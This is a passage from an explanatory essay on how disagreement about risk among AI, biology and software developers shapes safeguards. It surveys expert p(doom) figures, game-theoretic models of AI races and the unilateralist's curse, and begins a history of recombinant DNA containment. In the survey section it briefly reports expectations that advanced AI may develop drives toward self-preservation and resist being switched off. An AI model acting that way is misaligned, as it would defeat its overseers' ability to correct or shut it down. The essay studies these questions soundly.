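# How disagreement about risk among developers shapes which safety practices they adopt

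## What it means for developers to disagree about risk

People who develop a hazardous technology often disagree about how dangerous it is. When two laboratories work with the same virus, or two companies train similar AI models, one may take precautions that the other thinks unnecessary. An accident at the less careful organization can hurt people who had no say in its choices. The more careful organization also has to decide whether its precautions are still worth the money when a rival does without them.

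Developers disagree about risk in biology, software and artificial intelligence. Biologists grade their precautions by four biosafety levels, each a set of laboratory practices, equipment and building features for work with biological agents. An open-source project is software, often maintained by volunteers, whose code anyone may read, use and modify. A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. In all three fields, a safeguard is a practice, device or rule meant to lower the chance or size of harm. A developer's risk belief is its estimate of how likely and how severe that harm is, not including what the developer stands to gain.

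### Four reasons to choose different safeguards

Suppose a developer has to decide on one safeguard, say an extra month of testing before a release. In the simplest version of the decision, the developer adopts the safeguard if

p × L × e > c + w

where p is the chance of serious harm without the safeguard and L is the size of that harm. Together p and L make up the risk belief. The fraction of the harm that the developer expects the safeguard to prevent is e. On the cost side, c is the direct expense and w is what the developer expects to lose to rivals by moving later. The table sets L at 1,000 units for everyone and changes one other number at a time.

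| Developer | Chance of harm (p) | Share prevented (e) | Harm avoided | Direct cost (c) | Loss to rivals (w) | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 50% | 5 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Thinks harm less likely | 0.5% | 50% | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Has more at stake in winning | 1% | 50% | 5 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Pays more for caution | 1% | 50% | 5 | 5 | 1 | No |
| Doubts the safeguard works | 1% | 20% | 2 | 2 | 1 | No |

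Four of the five developers refuse to adopt the safety practice, but only one of them thinks the technology is less dangerous than the adopter does. That developer puts the chance of harm at 0.5% and would adopt the practice if shown proof that the chance is 1%. The other three already believe it is 1%, so the proof would not change their decision.

Psychologists have a similar list for individuals in protection motivation theory, which *Structural Model of the Healthcare Information Security Behavior of Nurses* applies to compliance with security policies. The list covers the perceived severity of a threat, a person's vulnerability to it, the rewards of carrying on as before, the burden of responding and the effectiveness of the response. It adds self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can carry out the precaution. Self-efficacy probably matters more for a volunteer who maintains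 software alone in the evenings than for a large company.

A commercial prize can make AI companies rush even when they agree about the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three AI companies that face the same hazard and compete for such a prize. In Gan's baseline, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Each company gains from arriving early and counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds. Removing the prize closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 69 percent if that chance is 25 percent. These shares are smaller if removing the shared-hazard problem comes first,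 and the inputs describe a scenario, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The broader point is that companies with identical beliefs about risk can all choose less caution than they would jointly prefer.

### Why observers mistake one reason for another

An outsider usually sees a developer's decision but has to guess the beliefs and preferences behind it. Economists have long known this problem, and *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists took as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski worked out what six types of proposer would do, combining two preferences (purely selfish, or caring equally about both players) with three beliefs about how likely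 the other player is to accept. With $100 to divide, four of the six types offer $50, and two of those four are purely selfish and offer it only because they fear a refusal.

A company's decision to skip a safety test, like the proposer's offer of $50, can have several explanations. The managers may think the hazard is small or the test is useless, or they may be afraid of a competitor. Manski's solution was to ask people directly for their probabilities. This works better with anonymous survey respondents than with companies, which can have commercial or legal reasons to present a business decision as a judgment about risk.

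Even a developer's frank estimate of risk may not explain how cautiously it acts. *P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have all mentioned figures of roughly 10 to 25 percent while their companies continue to build AI. They may continue because they value the potential benefits highly, trust their own safeguards, or expect that rivals would build the same systems anyway, so that stopping would prevent little harm. Their estimates alone don't show which of these reasons applies.

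These figures also refer to different events. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a 50 percent estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI, in a list concerned with human extinction after a loss of control. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and it includes harm that people, organizations and states might do with AI. This difference could explain part of the apparent gap between the two men's estimates.

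### How far AI experts disagree

In a survey, at least, many people answer the same question. For the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023, all of whom had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was also 5 percent when the question covered only the next 100 years. A third version, about humans' inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome, produced a median of 10 percent. The higher figure is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Different respondents answered each version, but the wording evidently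 affected the answers a good deal. Between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the version, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

The medians don't show most of the disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the broadest question and found that the middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The researchers also disagreed about policy. When Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35 percent said slower, 38 percent said faster and the rest chose the current speed.

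A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), examined what lies behind the numbers. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and four of these relate closely to the reasons above.

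| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

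The 77 percent looks less like a consensus beside the 43 percent in the next row. The two shares add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. People can share a "concern" and still estimate the harm very differently.

Field also found that people's answers were correlated. Those who think the risks are overstated tend to expect AI to remain a tool without goals of its own, and to trust that it can be switched off. Others expect advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation, and they worry more. A low estimate of the harm and confidence in a safeguard are separate reasons for doing less, but here the same people hold both, so it is harder for an observer to tell which reason is influencing them. Cost seems to divide people less. All three groups reject the idea that safety work wastes time, industry most firmly, though it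 is easier to agree that safety work is worthwhile in general than to pay for it.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. About 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with quite different goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation is weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about it. The group comparisons also need caution because the sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.

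Experts still disagree in newer surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid. So some of the disagreement about danger comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in forecasts from an earlier round of the same panel came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

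*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. It describes a Delphi study, run in late 2025 with 272 participants, in which experts saw one another's reasoning between rounds and could revise their answers. The panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10 percent for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The study defined catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than a tenth of humanity. When the panel assumed "pragmatic" precautions, its average estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell from about 22 percent to 12, a reduction of a little under half.

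People who have made AI risk their career disagree at least as much. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Worried people are more likely to attend such a summit, which explains a high median but not such a wide range.

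All of this evidence is about researchers and forecasters, few of whom decide which safeguards a frontier AI company adopts. The executives who do decide have often given higher estimates of the risk than the typical researcher.

### The floor, and agreement on paper

Developers whose beliefs about risk differ this much are likely to differ in their safeguards too. The floor is the lowest level of safeguards that any relevant actor keeps in practice, whatever it has promised. An actor is relevant if it could cause the harm in question. If nine laboratories filter their exhaust air and a tenth does not, the floor is no filtering, however good the other nine filters are. The tenth laboratory may be the one that thinks the work is safest, or it may just be the poorest. Formal models give conditions under which the floor determines the outcome for everyone.

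Companies can appear to have raised the minimum safety standard when they have only adopted the same paperwork. They converge in form when they use the same kind of document, ladder or label, as when AI companies publish safety frameworks, and in practice when they take the same precautions against the same hazard. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes the accord as committing them to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties. Signing it is convergence in form, whereas convergence in practice would mean, for example, that two signatories that got the same alarming test result would both hold back their models.

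### How one actor's laxity reaches the others

One actor's carelessness affects others most directly through the harm it causes. A virus that escapes from one laboratory can infect people who live near another, and a flaw in a shared software component exposes every program that uses it. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one AI company wipes out what all of them hoped to gain. Even if careful actors keep their safeguards, those safeguards protect them less when others are careless.

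Competition affects how careful developers behave. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a developer that slows down for safety bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. If customers and investors move to a faster rival, the careful developer may relax its practices without changing its mind about the danger. Under competition, caution spreads less readily than laxity. In Gan's model, when a single company adopts the slower pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way.

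Lax conduct can also become the norm without any money changing hands. Newcomers copy what established firms do, and managers ask why their team needs a step that nobody else takes. After a few years, people in the field may no longer see the lower standard as a choice.

Other pressures can push lagging developers to improve. A large buyer can refuse products that fail a security check, a research funder can make a grant conditional on proper containment, and insurers can charge careless clients more. Laws, if enforced, reach actors who care about none of this. In the terms of the inequality, these measures mostly increase the penalty for carelessness and leave the belief about risk unchanged, so they can work on a developer who remains convinced that the danger is slight. Aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power have relied on mandatory standards and liability for this purpose, but Saeri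 and colleagues judged in June 2026 that the equivalents for AI were nascent or absent. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

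## When the least cautious developer sets the level for all: the formal models

The claim that the least careful actor determines everyone's safety comes from the economics of public goods. A public good, such as flood protection, benefits people whether or not they helped provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that any individual provides. The standard example is a low-lying island where each resident builds one stretch of the sea wall, and the water comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for a vaccine and one good vaccine is enough.

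Many hazards fall between the sum and the weakest link. In a later correction, Hirshleifer ranked contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. The result is the ordinary sum if every weight is one, and the weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero. Laboratory accidents are probably best described by weights that decline gradually, since the least careful laboratory is the most likely source of an escape but a careful one can have one too.

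The weakest-link rule gives people a good reason to contribute, because someone who skimps on the sea wall floods their own house and can't count on the neighbors to make up the difference. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) report experiments in which people left the work to others least often under the weakest-link rule and most often under the best-shot rule. Cooperation is still imperfect. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg studied weakest-link situations in which each person knows only their own costs. They found several equilibria, meaning sets of choices from which nobody gains by changing alone, and even the best was inefficient.

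### Adding competition

Developers of a technology often gain an advantage by using fewer safeguards, whereas nobody on the island gains one by building a lower wall than the neighbors. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, added this incentive to the weakest-link case.

In Polborn's model, each of N players develops a version of the same technology and chooses x, how loosely to restrict it. A higher x makes the technology both more powerful and more dangerous. If any player's x reaches a critical level, it causes a catastrophe for everyone, but nobody knows that level beforehand. F(x) is the probability that the critical level is at or below x, so the chance of catastrophe is F(x_max), where x_max is the loosest choice any player makes. This is a weakest-link risk because its size depends only on the least careful player.

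If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. Player i's chance of winning is x_i^α divided by the sum of all the players' x^α. The exponent α measures how decisive a technical advantage is. When α is close to zero, everyone has about the same chance whatever they built, and when it is very large the most powerful technology almost certainly wins. Winning is worth π_i to player i, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe costs each player 1. The expected payoff is

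U_i = [1 − F(x_max)] × [x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α)] × π_i − F(x_max)

The stake π is the value of the prize relative to the harm of the catastrophe. A player with π = 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between winning and catastrophe. A player with π = 0.2 would accept such a gamble only if the chance of catastrophe was below one in six. Polborn illustrates π = 0 with the first reaction of Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. When Compton heard that an atomic bomb might set off an explosion of the ocean, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending humanity. He later agreed to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, which implies a π slightly above zero.

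Now take a player who is stricter than at least one rival. If this player loosens a little, the chance of catastrophe stays the same, because it depends on the loosest player, but the chance of winning goes up. The stricter player therefore keeps loosening until it has caught up. In equilibrium all the players choose the same x, even if some of them fear the catastrophe far more than others do. (Polborn considers only equilibria in which nobody chooses at random.)

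Whether a shared level x can last depends on whether anyone wants to go beyond it. A player who loosens slightly more than the rest improves its chance of winning at the rate α(N − 1)/(N²x). It also raises the chance of catastrophe at the rate F′(x), the slope of F. The catastrophe would cost it 1 plus the π/N that it could otherwise expect from the competition. The player stays where it is if

[1 − F(x)] × π × α(N − 1)/(N²x) ≤ F′(x) × (1 + π/N)

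Moving the terms around gives Polborn's condition:

((N − 1)/N²) × (π/(1 + π/N)) × α ≤ ε(x), where ε(x) = x × F′(x)/(1 − F(x))

Polborn calls ε(x) the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by one percent. The left side grows with π, so the player with the highest π is the first to deviate from x. If that player has no reason to deviate, neither does anyone else, which is why only the most reckless player matters. The condition rules out only small deviations, and a full test must also rule out large ones, but the two tests agree in the example below.

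Total recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a player who keeps some restrictions when all the others have dropped theirs is less likely to win and no safer. Hirshleifer argued that players in weakest-link situations would naturally settle on the best equilibrium. Polborn notes that only the best equilibrium remains if players move one after another, but the model doesn't guarantee that outcome if they choose at the same time.

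The result that all players end up at exactly the same level is more fragile, because it assumes that loosening requires no investment. If a higher x requires heavy investment, players with much less to gain may stop at a lower level than the most eager player, who still determines the chance of catastrophe.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two players and α = 1. Levels up to x = 0.1 are completely safe. Above that, the chance of catastrophe is F(x) = 0.5(x − 0.1), so x = 0.3 gives a 10 percent chance.

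If both players have π = 0.2, the left side of the condition is 1/4 × 0.2/1.1 = 0.045. Just above x = 0.1, the survival elasticity is 0.5 × 0.1/1 = 0.05. This is larger than the left side, so neither player wants to go further and both can stay at the safe level.

If a player with π = 1 replaces one of them, the left side for that player is 1/4 × 1/1.5 = 0.167. This is well above 0.05, so x = 0.1 is no longer an equilibrium. The elasticity rises with x and reaches 0.15/0.9 = 0.167 at x = 0.3. This is now the most restrained equilibrium, and it carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

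The cautious player also loosens to x = 0.3, where its payoff is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.01, compared with 0.1 when both players were at the safe level. If it stayed at x = 0.1 alone, it would get −0.055, because it would face the same 10 percent chance of catastrophe and win only a quarter of the time otherwise. The reckless player also loses, getting 0.35 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both stayed at x = 0.1, but it does better by loosening as long as the other player is at that level. Both would therefore gain from a rule that held them to the safe level.

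### When the players disagree about the hazard

Polborn's players differ in what they stand to gain, but they all know the same F and so have the same belief about risk. The following extension, which is not in Polborn's paper, keeps his condition but lets one player be wrong about F.

If one of the two earlier players with π = 0.2 thinks the hazard is 3.4 times smaller than it really is, that player puts the chance of catastrophe at x = 0.3 at 2.9 percent, when the true figure is 10 percent. It believes the slope of F is 0.5/3.4 = 0.147, so it calculates an elasticity of 0.147 × 0.3/0.971 = 0.045. That equals the left side for π = 0.2, so x = 0.3 is the lowest level at which this player is content. The other player knows the true hazard but matches this level, for the same reason as before. An optimist with a small stake therefore has the same effect as a well-informed player with a stake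 five times as large.

An error by a factor of 3.4 is much smaller than the disagreement Kauk found among AI researchers. The table compares this case with the earlier ones and two new ones, all calculated from Polborn's condition with the same F.

| Players | Most restrained equilibrium (x) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two with π = 0.2 | 0.10 | 0% |
| One with π = 0.2, one with π = 1 | 0.30 | 10% |
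| Two with π = 0.2, one of whom thinks the hazard 3.4 times smaller | 0.30 | 10% |
| Two with π = 0.2, but α = 3 | 0.25 | 7.6% |
| Ten, of whom the most reckless has π = 1 | 0.16 | 2.9% |

With α = 3, two cautious players with accurate beliefs give up the safe level only because a small technical advantage now counts for more. Less intuitively, each player has less reason to relax safety in a field of ten, because doing so is less likely to win the prize and a catastrophe would be just as bad for that player. Polborn concludes that two competitors are the worst case as long as no player's π is above 1.

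Correcting the optimist's belief may not be enough to restore the safe level. Suppose a study convinces the optimist of the true hazard. Both players would now prefer to move together from x = 0.3 to 0.1, but x = 0.3 is still an equilibrium, because whoever tightens first loses ground and leaves the risk unchanged. The evidence makes the safer level possible again, but the players still have to coordinate to reach it.

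### The unilateralist's curse

The least worried actor can also prevail even when the actors are not competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take a step that affects all the others, such as publishing the genome of a dangerous virus. If each acts on their own judgment, someone takes the step more often than is optimal. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the agent who most underestimates the harm tends to decide for everybody.

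Suppose five laboratories could each publish the genome, and publishing would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that someone publishes. With twenty equally careful laboratories, that chance rises to 88 percent because there are more laboratories that could make the mistake.

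The calculation assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed study, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that someone publishes is closer to 10 percent. Experts who disagree widely, as AI researchers do, are unlikely to share the same error, so the curse is a more serious problem for them.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages agents from acting on their own judgment alone. In the example, if three of the five laboratories had to agree before publication, the chance of wrongly publishing would be below 1 percent. Giving every laboratory a veto would make that mistake rarer still, but it could also block beneficial publication. If each laboratory had a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking a beneficial publication harmful, at least one would block it 41 percent of the time.

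The curse applies most directly to acts that nobody can undo, such as publishing information or releasing an open-weight AI model, whose parameters anyone can download. Polborn's model better fits ongoing decisions, such as how long to test a product, where developers can watch one another and adjust.

### Who can cause the disaster in an AI race

The best-known early model of an AI race is Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit it with first formalizing the "race to the bottom" in AI. In the model, several teams try to build a powerful AI first, and a team that skimps on safety is more likely to win. Knowing too much about a rival's progress can tempt a team to skimp more. Polborn points out that the race ends when one team succeeds, so only the winner's precautions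 affect the risk.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) compares this assumption with one in which every developer can cause a disaster independently. The choice of assumption affects what a careful developer can achieve. Suppose one developer's technology has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 10 percent chance.

| Whose safeguards count | Chance of disaster | Chance if the careful developer cuts its own risk to zero |
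|---|---|---|
| Only the least careful developer's | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone's, independently | 11.8% | 10% |
| Only the winner's, with even odds of winning | 6% | 5% |

Extra care reduces the risk in every row except the weakest-link one. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it also helps to have the careful developer in front. The risk falls from 6 percent to 3.6 percent when that developer has an 80 percent chance of winning. This is one reason a safety-minded company might want to stay at the frontier.

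Jensen and colleagues also let the developers disagree about how hard safety is. Each one buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer that thinks safety is easy devotes less computing power to it, even if it fears a disaster as much as its rival does. They then asked which of two developers an outsider should help with cheaper computing power. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivial, it is better to help the other one. If their beliefs are closer, helping the more cautious developer often makes the outcome less safe. They found similar results for developers that differ in how much a disaster would harm them. Their explanation for those results is that the less cautious developer is more sensitive to competitive pressure, so when its rival gets help, it puts less into safety to keep up, and the cautious developer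 may not be able to compensate.

These findings come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values, so they describe how it usually behaves and are not proofs. They suggest that a modest lead for the slightly more careful company does not guarantee safety, because the company behind it may respond by becoming less careful.

### Racing because you trust yourself more

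In the models described so far, underestimating the danger makes a developer less cautious. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes how fear of the danger can have the same effect. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Whoever deploys first wins the whole prize, worth V, at a cost of I. If a deployment fails, each player loses D, whoever caused the failure. Let q be the chance that a deployment is safe. The player who goes first expects qV − (1 − q)D − I, and the one who comes second expects −(1 − q)D. The term with D is the same in both, so it cancels out when a player compares them, and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to go first.

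If each player trusts itself more than its rival, D comes back in, but with the opposite sign from what one might expect. The advantage of going first becomes

q_self × V − I + D × (q_self − q_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", and the resulting predicament is the Saviour's Trap. Suppose deployment costs 90 and a player rates its own chance of success at 90 percent. If it thinks its rival is equally safe, it deploys first once the prize is worth 100. If it puts the rival's chance at 80 percent and the loss from a catastrophe at 500, it deploys first for a prize of 44. If the rival's chance is still 80 percent but a catastrophe would cost 1,000, it deploys even for a worthless prize, just to keep the rival from doing so.

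Tan cites the reasons Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have given for building advanced AI as examples of this thinking. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, but at least one of them must be wrong. Tan presents the result as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but the error differs. The actor in Bostrom and colleagues' model underestimates the harm from its own act, while Tan's actor may judge the danger correctly and be wrong only about its rival.

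The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival is certain to deploy, since Tan compares only going first with going second. This leaves out the option of both players holding back, which would avoid the catastrophe altogether. Tan acknowledges that other economists, who modeled the choice before a race begins, found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. The Saviour's Trap is therefore most convincing for a developer who has good reason to think that the rival can't be stopped.

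### More developers, and one that slows down

Polborn's finding that additional competitors reduce the danger has not held up in other models, including one he co-wrote. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical point, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Asked why, Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), "Because other firms are racing." A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe.

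Adding competitors raises the risk in Gan's model too. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into making AI more capable. With three, each puts in 50 percent, and with four or five, each puts in the maximum of 95 percent. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent to 75 percent and then to 81 percent.

The models disagree partly because they treat the source of the harm differently. In Polborn's weakest-link case, a player who goes beyond the rest causes all of the added risk and faces all of it. In Gan's baseline, each lab contributes a share of the industry's hazard that shrinks as more labs join, so each has less reason to hold back. Whether a larger field is safer thus depends on whether the hazard is closer to a weakest link or to a sum, which nobody has settled for AI.

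In these models, a lone developer that slows down reduces the risk modestly. When one of Gan's three labs almost stops its capability research, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 percent of computing power to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. If all three labs followed the same rule, it would fall to 6 percent, so the lone lab achieves 27 percent of the possible reduction. If the lone lab instead cuts its capability research only to 10 percent of computing power, the risk falls to 68 percent.

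Rivals might even speed up when one lab slows down. In Gan's model, their response to a small slowdown depends on how large the prize is compared with what each surviving lab keeps whether it wins or not. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that amount and speed up if it is less. Gan's baseline is exactly at the dividing line. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to the Harris School, they find that competitors should slow down when one company can convincingly commit to safer and slower development. The commitment has to be convincing because rivals have little reason to slow down if the company could quietly speed up again.

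### When rivals hold each other back

Competitors don't always make each other less safe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two firms that can race, pause or choose any speed in between, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The more advanced firm therefore sets the risk for both, as in a weakest-link case, but the firms can respond to each other over time.

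Let a be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, b the rate at which it shrinks with the rival's, and h the effective hazard of racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that

- if h is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't keep to the safe pace forever;
- if h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria;
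- if h is above (1 − g)a, keeping pace is still an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one of their examples h is 0.9, which lies between them, so either outcome is possible. Against a rival that always races, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races. If the rival would slow down too, the firm does better by slowing down. The technology and the hazard are the same in both cases, so the firms' choices depend on what they expect of each other.

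The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree about the hazard, but the reasoning suggests that if they disagreed, the less worried firm could rule out lasting restraint. A firm can always guarantee itself at least the payoff from racing, whatever its rival does. If it believes that h is below the lower cutoff, it expects a higher payoff from racing than from permanent restraint, so it has no reason to cooperate. Lasting restraint therefore requires both firms to believe that the hazard is high enough.

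Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. Suppose a firm's internal models become visible only when it deploys them, after a delay of L. A firm that secretly races can gain a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. When the hazard is in the middle range, the safe pace may last only if this delay is short enough, though a high enough hazard sustains the safe pace even with long delays. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

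Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about governments. They model two states that can either race toward superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. If both states consider a catastrophe severe enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. If they consider it less severe, they may race, or each may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat. In an outcome the paper calls "Subversion", the leading state pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the one behind races because it sees a chance to catch up. The leader keeps its safeguards even though its rival has dropped its own, which can't happen in Polborn's basic model, but the world is still exposed to the risk the rival creates.

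### What has to be true for the floor to bind

The least cautious developer sets the level for everyone only under certain conditions. Anthropic has applied weakest-link reasoning to its own safeguards, so it matters whether these conditions hold in practice.

This result depends on a technical advantage being decisive. In the worked example, the player with π = 1 pushed both players to x = 0.3 when α was 1. If α is 0.3, the same player stays at the safe level of 0.1, because loosening no longer gains it enough. *Racing to the Precipice* and most later models assume that finishing first is valuable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the benefits of winning may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, AI developers have more room to be careful than they think. However, they act on their own opinion of the prize, so a mistaken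 belief in a decisive advantage could have the same effect as a real one.

The least cautious developer sets the level for all only when the harm is shared. A careful company has little to fear from an accident that hurts only its rival, and it can keep its safeguards if its customers value them. Shared harm also restrains reckless developers. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player stops at x = 0.3 because it would die in the catastrophe too. If all the harm fell on outsiders, neither it nor the cautious player would have a reason to stop short of the maximum. Developers who expect to escape the harm are therefore more dangerous than the players in the model.

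Developers also need to know roughly what the others are doing. A cautious player loosens its restrictions because it knows, or correctly guesses, that its rival has loosened theirs, so visible laxity can spread. Restraint depends just as much on visibility, as Fudenberg and Koh's delays show. In Gan's model, labs that published all their findings immediately would slow down to the pace a common rule would set, since none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they release also helps foreign rivals. When conduct is hidden, each developer has to rely on its beliefs about its rivals as well as about the hazard.

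The last condition is that nobody enforces a higher standard from outside. In the worked example, a guaranteed fine of 0.09 for going above x = 0.1 would stop the player with π = 1, because the most it could gain by doing so is slightly less than the fine. That fine is under a tenth of the player's loss in a catastrophe. For the optimist with π = 0.2, a fine of 0.02 would be enough. Real enforcers would need larger fines because they don't catch every violation.

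How much a rule reduces risk also depends on which behavior it covers. Gan calculates the effect of requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, while letting each choose its own speed. The labs would race harder, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 percent to 54 percent. Adding a common limit on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

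## Recombinant DNA: agreeing on containment without agreeing on the risk

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In a typical experiment of the 1970s, a biologist spliced a gene from an animal or a virus into a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium then copied the foreign gene every time it divided. Biologists hoped to use the method to make cheap insulin and to study cancer in a new way. But a common bacterium might also acquire something harmful, and a person might carry it out of the laboratory in their gut. Biologists disagreed about how likely that was, but they came to work under the same rules.

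### The 1974 moratorium

The dispute began with a planned experiment, which *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in newborn laboratory animals, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, urged Berg to stop the work because the bacteria might spread a cancer gene through the human population. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

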